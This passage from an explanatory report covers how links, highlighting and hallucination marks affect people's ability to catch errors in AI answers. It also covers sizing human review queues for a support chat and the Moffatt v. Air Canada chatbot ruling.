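Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Links helped people tell the two apart, so they accepted more right answers and caught more errors. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the gain in errors caught. But people caught 30.3% of errors when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million.

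The links were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. Those who opened a source caught 37.0% of the AI's errors, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Some of that difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. In the medical experiment, people reported relying on the linked pages for about two-thirds of questions, but the software recorded clicks for only about a third of them. One participant wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

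Showing the relevant passage saves the reader a click. *HoT* (2025) tested a related method that highlights the facts in a question that each part of the answer relies on. With these highlights, people checked answers nearly 25% faster, taking about 47 seconds per answer. They accepted 84% of right answers but caught only 55% of wrong ones, barely more than they would have caught by guessing at random.

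### Marking the doubtful sentence

A mark on a particular claim shows the reader where to look. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports that, in an experiment on choosing a car, color-coded highlighting of doubtful information substantially increased how often people noticed errors.

In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) studied how much detail such marks need. They wrote documents about fictional companies, so that nobody could already know the facts, and had GPT-5 write answers from them. Many of the answers contained a planted contradiction, an unsupported addition or both. Twelve people read the answers and took short quizzes on the facts. They could open the documents with one click and had five minutes for each answer. Everyone used all four versions of the display.

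| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one color | 84.4% |
| Separate colors for contradictions and additions | 87.5% |
| Separate colors and a written reason for each mark | 86.9% |

Participants did better with any of the three kinds of marks than with none. The differences among the three could be chance, but participants ranked the version with reasons as the most useful. They opened the documents less often with it, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12, although the evidence for that drop is weak. Quiz accuracy doesn't separately measure how many correct statements people rejected.

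The detector in this experiment marked all 104 unsupported sentences and wrongly marked only 19 of the 501 supported ones. Few deployed detectors are that accurate, so the gain in a real support chat would probably be smaller.

Do and Geyer (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Hide or Highlight*. They gave 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong, along with a Wikipedia link for checking them. Each person saw one of five versions, then judged whether particular statements were correct.

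| Version | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Original text | 78% |
| Doubtful parts in orange | 66% |
| Reliable parts in blue | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% |

In the vague version, "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". Both ways of hiding doubtful content did significantly better than orange highlighting. The highlighted version did worse than the original text, but not significantly. So many facts were wrong that much of the text was orange, which may explain why the marks didn't help as they did in the Japanese study.

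The labels came from human annotators, and the researchers corrected the rewritten text by hand. Real detectors also flag correct claims, and a reader can't recover one that the system has removed but can still check one that it has highlighted. For the free-trial answer, a support chat could mark "verification is not required" and print the help page's sentence beside it: new users "must verify their identity before activation." For the invented email support, it could add, "The help pages don't mention this." The customer could then check both claims without opening the help pages.

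### Does unmarked text look verified?

If a system marks one sentence in an answer in orange as a warning, a reader may assume that it has confirmed the others. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of an answer, warns of this and advises against designs that imply that unmarked text has passed a check. The risk is greatest for the repeated errors that inconsistency checks miss. The paper doesn't test how readers behave.

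One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a label marking an answer as very confident to mean "you double-checked, you verified," and thought she wouldn't need to check the answer herself.

The closest direct test is a small addition to the Japanese experiment. After the main trials, Kamei and colleagues gave the same 12 people 20 more answers and reversed the detector's labels on ten of them. Quiz accuracy was 90.0% with normal labels and 78.6% with reversed ones, and the lower figure is about the same as accuracy with no marks in the main trials. The two sets used different questions, so part of the gap may come from difficulty. Reversing the labels also both marks good sentences and removes marks from bad ones, so the test can't show which change lowered accuracy.

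A simple calculation shows when marks could do harm. Let r be the detector's recall, m the share of marked errors that a reader recognizes, and n the share of unmarked errors that the reader still finds:

errors caught = r·m + (1 − r)·n

Suppose a reader catches 25% of errors without any marks. With marks, the reader recognizes 60% of the marked errors but relaxes and finds only 5% of the others. The reader then catches 48% of all errors if the detector's recall is 78%, but only 18% if its recall is 23%. In this example, marks help only if recall is above about 36%. LettuceDetect's recall was 78% on RAGTruth's original labels and 23% on the stricter RAGTruth++ labels, so an operator could easily think the marks were helping readers catch errors when they were causing readers to miss more.

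### Sixty-five hours of review a day

Employees can check flagged answers before customers see them, but their time is limited. Suppose a support chat gives 10,000 answers a day, the detector flags 13% of them, and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing the 1,300 flagged answers would take 65 hours a day. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, the company needs 11 reviewers.

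If 29% of the flags are right, as in the earlier example with a 5% base rate, the reviewers see about 377 real errors and 923 good answers. They spend about ten minutes of review for each real error they find. The other 123 of the day's 500 errors never reach the reviewers, because the detector doesn't flag them.

Eleven people would be busy 98% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a busy hour. For one reviewer whose cases arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for the average wait before a review starts is:

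wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With three-minute reviews, the wait is 12 minutes at 80% and 57 minutes at 95%. A team that shares a queue has shorter waits, but those waits also rise steeply near full capacity. A customer in a live chat won't wait an hour, so the company needs spare reviewers or fewer flags.

The review queue also needs an order of priority. Sorting by the detector's score puts the most suspect answers first, even if they would harm nobody. When every review takes the same time, it is better to sort by the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause.

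| Flagged claim | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline for a refund | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| The length of the trial | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| The color of a button | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The button claim is the most likely to be wrong but should be reviewed last. With 20 hours of review time instead of 65, the team could check the 400 flags with the highest expected harm. The system needs a default for the other 900, such as removing the flagged claim or serving the answer with a mark on it, so that customers don't give up waiting for a review.

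### What reviewers miss

Reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh. The trained annotators of the TRIVIA+ dataset were each only about 77% accurate when working alone. In support work, about seven in ten flagged answers are fine, so a tired reviewer who has approved several good answers in a row may start approving everything. The log will still record each answer as checked.

An operator can measure how many errors reviewers miss by secretly adding answers with known errors to the queue. If a reviewer passes 10 of 50 planted answers, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 33%. Comparing results from the start and end of a shift can show whether fatigue is part of the cause. Review times can help show this too. If a check that used to take three minutes now takes ten seconds, the reviewer probably isn't checking the answer. The planted errors should include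 small ones, such as a wrong date in an otherwise correct paragraph, because participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues found those hardest to notice. The system must also keep planted answers from reaching customers.

The review screen should show the flagged claim beside the most relevant source passage and make the full documents easy to open. Given the experiments on explanations, designers should be careful about showing a detector's written reasons, because a reviewer who reads a persuasive reason first may accept it without looking at the source.

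### Using the verdicts

A reviewer's verdict is useful beyond the flagged answer if it records what caused the flag, such as an outdated document or a false alarm, as well as whether the answer was wrong.

Reviewers' verdicts on false alarms can help the operator set a better threshold. Suppose 500 of the 1,300 daily flags have scores just above the threshold, and only 25 of those 500 catch real errors. Reviewing them takes 25 hours, or one hour for each error found. The other 800 flags contain 352 errors, nearly nine for each hour of review. The operator could raise the threshold for topics where errors do little harm and keep it where it is for fees and deadlines. It still has to sample unflagged answers.

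Fixing a document can save even more work. Two help pages that give different trial lengths might cause 40 flags a day, which take two hours to review. Correcting the outdated page ends those flags and also fixes the wrong answers that the detector missed.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company that leaves customers to find the errors may have to pay for them. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

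Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued." But the reply linked to a page stating that the policy doesn't cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

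Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for its website, including the chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money.

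The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers answered that it had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (Human review has its limits here too: two addition mistakes in the decision make the damages C$20 too low by its own figures.)

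The decision doesn't rule on disclaimers, but its reasoning counts against a company that relies on one. It found that a customer doesn't have to open a linked page to check the chatbot's answer, and a line such as "Answers may contain errors, see our website" asks for much the same check. A prominent warning beside the exact claim might still make it less reasonable to rely on that claim. Contract terms might also protect a company, but Air Canada's attempt at that defense failed because the airline didn't submit the terms.

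The case is a limited precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but still advises companies to warn consumers about an AI tool's limitations. Air Canada also gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was, so the error may not have come from a language model. Either way, a groundedness check against the linked page should have flagged the answer, because the answer contradicts the page.

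Courts have treated professionals differently from customers. Blanchard and colleagues cite cases in several jurisdictions in which judges sanctioned lawyers for filing citations invented by AI. The judges held that the lawyers had failed to verify their work, and did not excuse the errors as the tool's. A company whose AI serves lawyers may therefore be able to expect more checking from its users than an airline can from a bereaved passenger.
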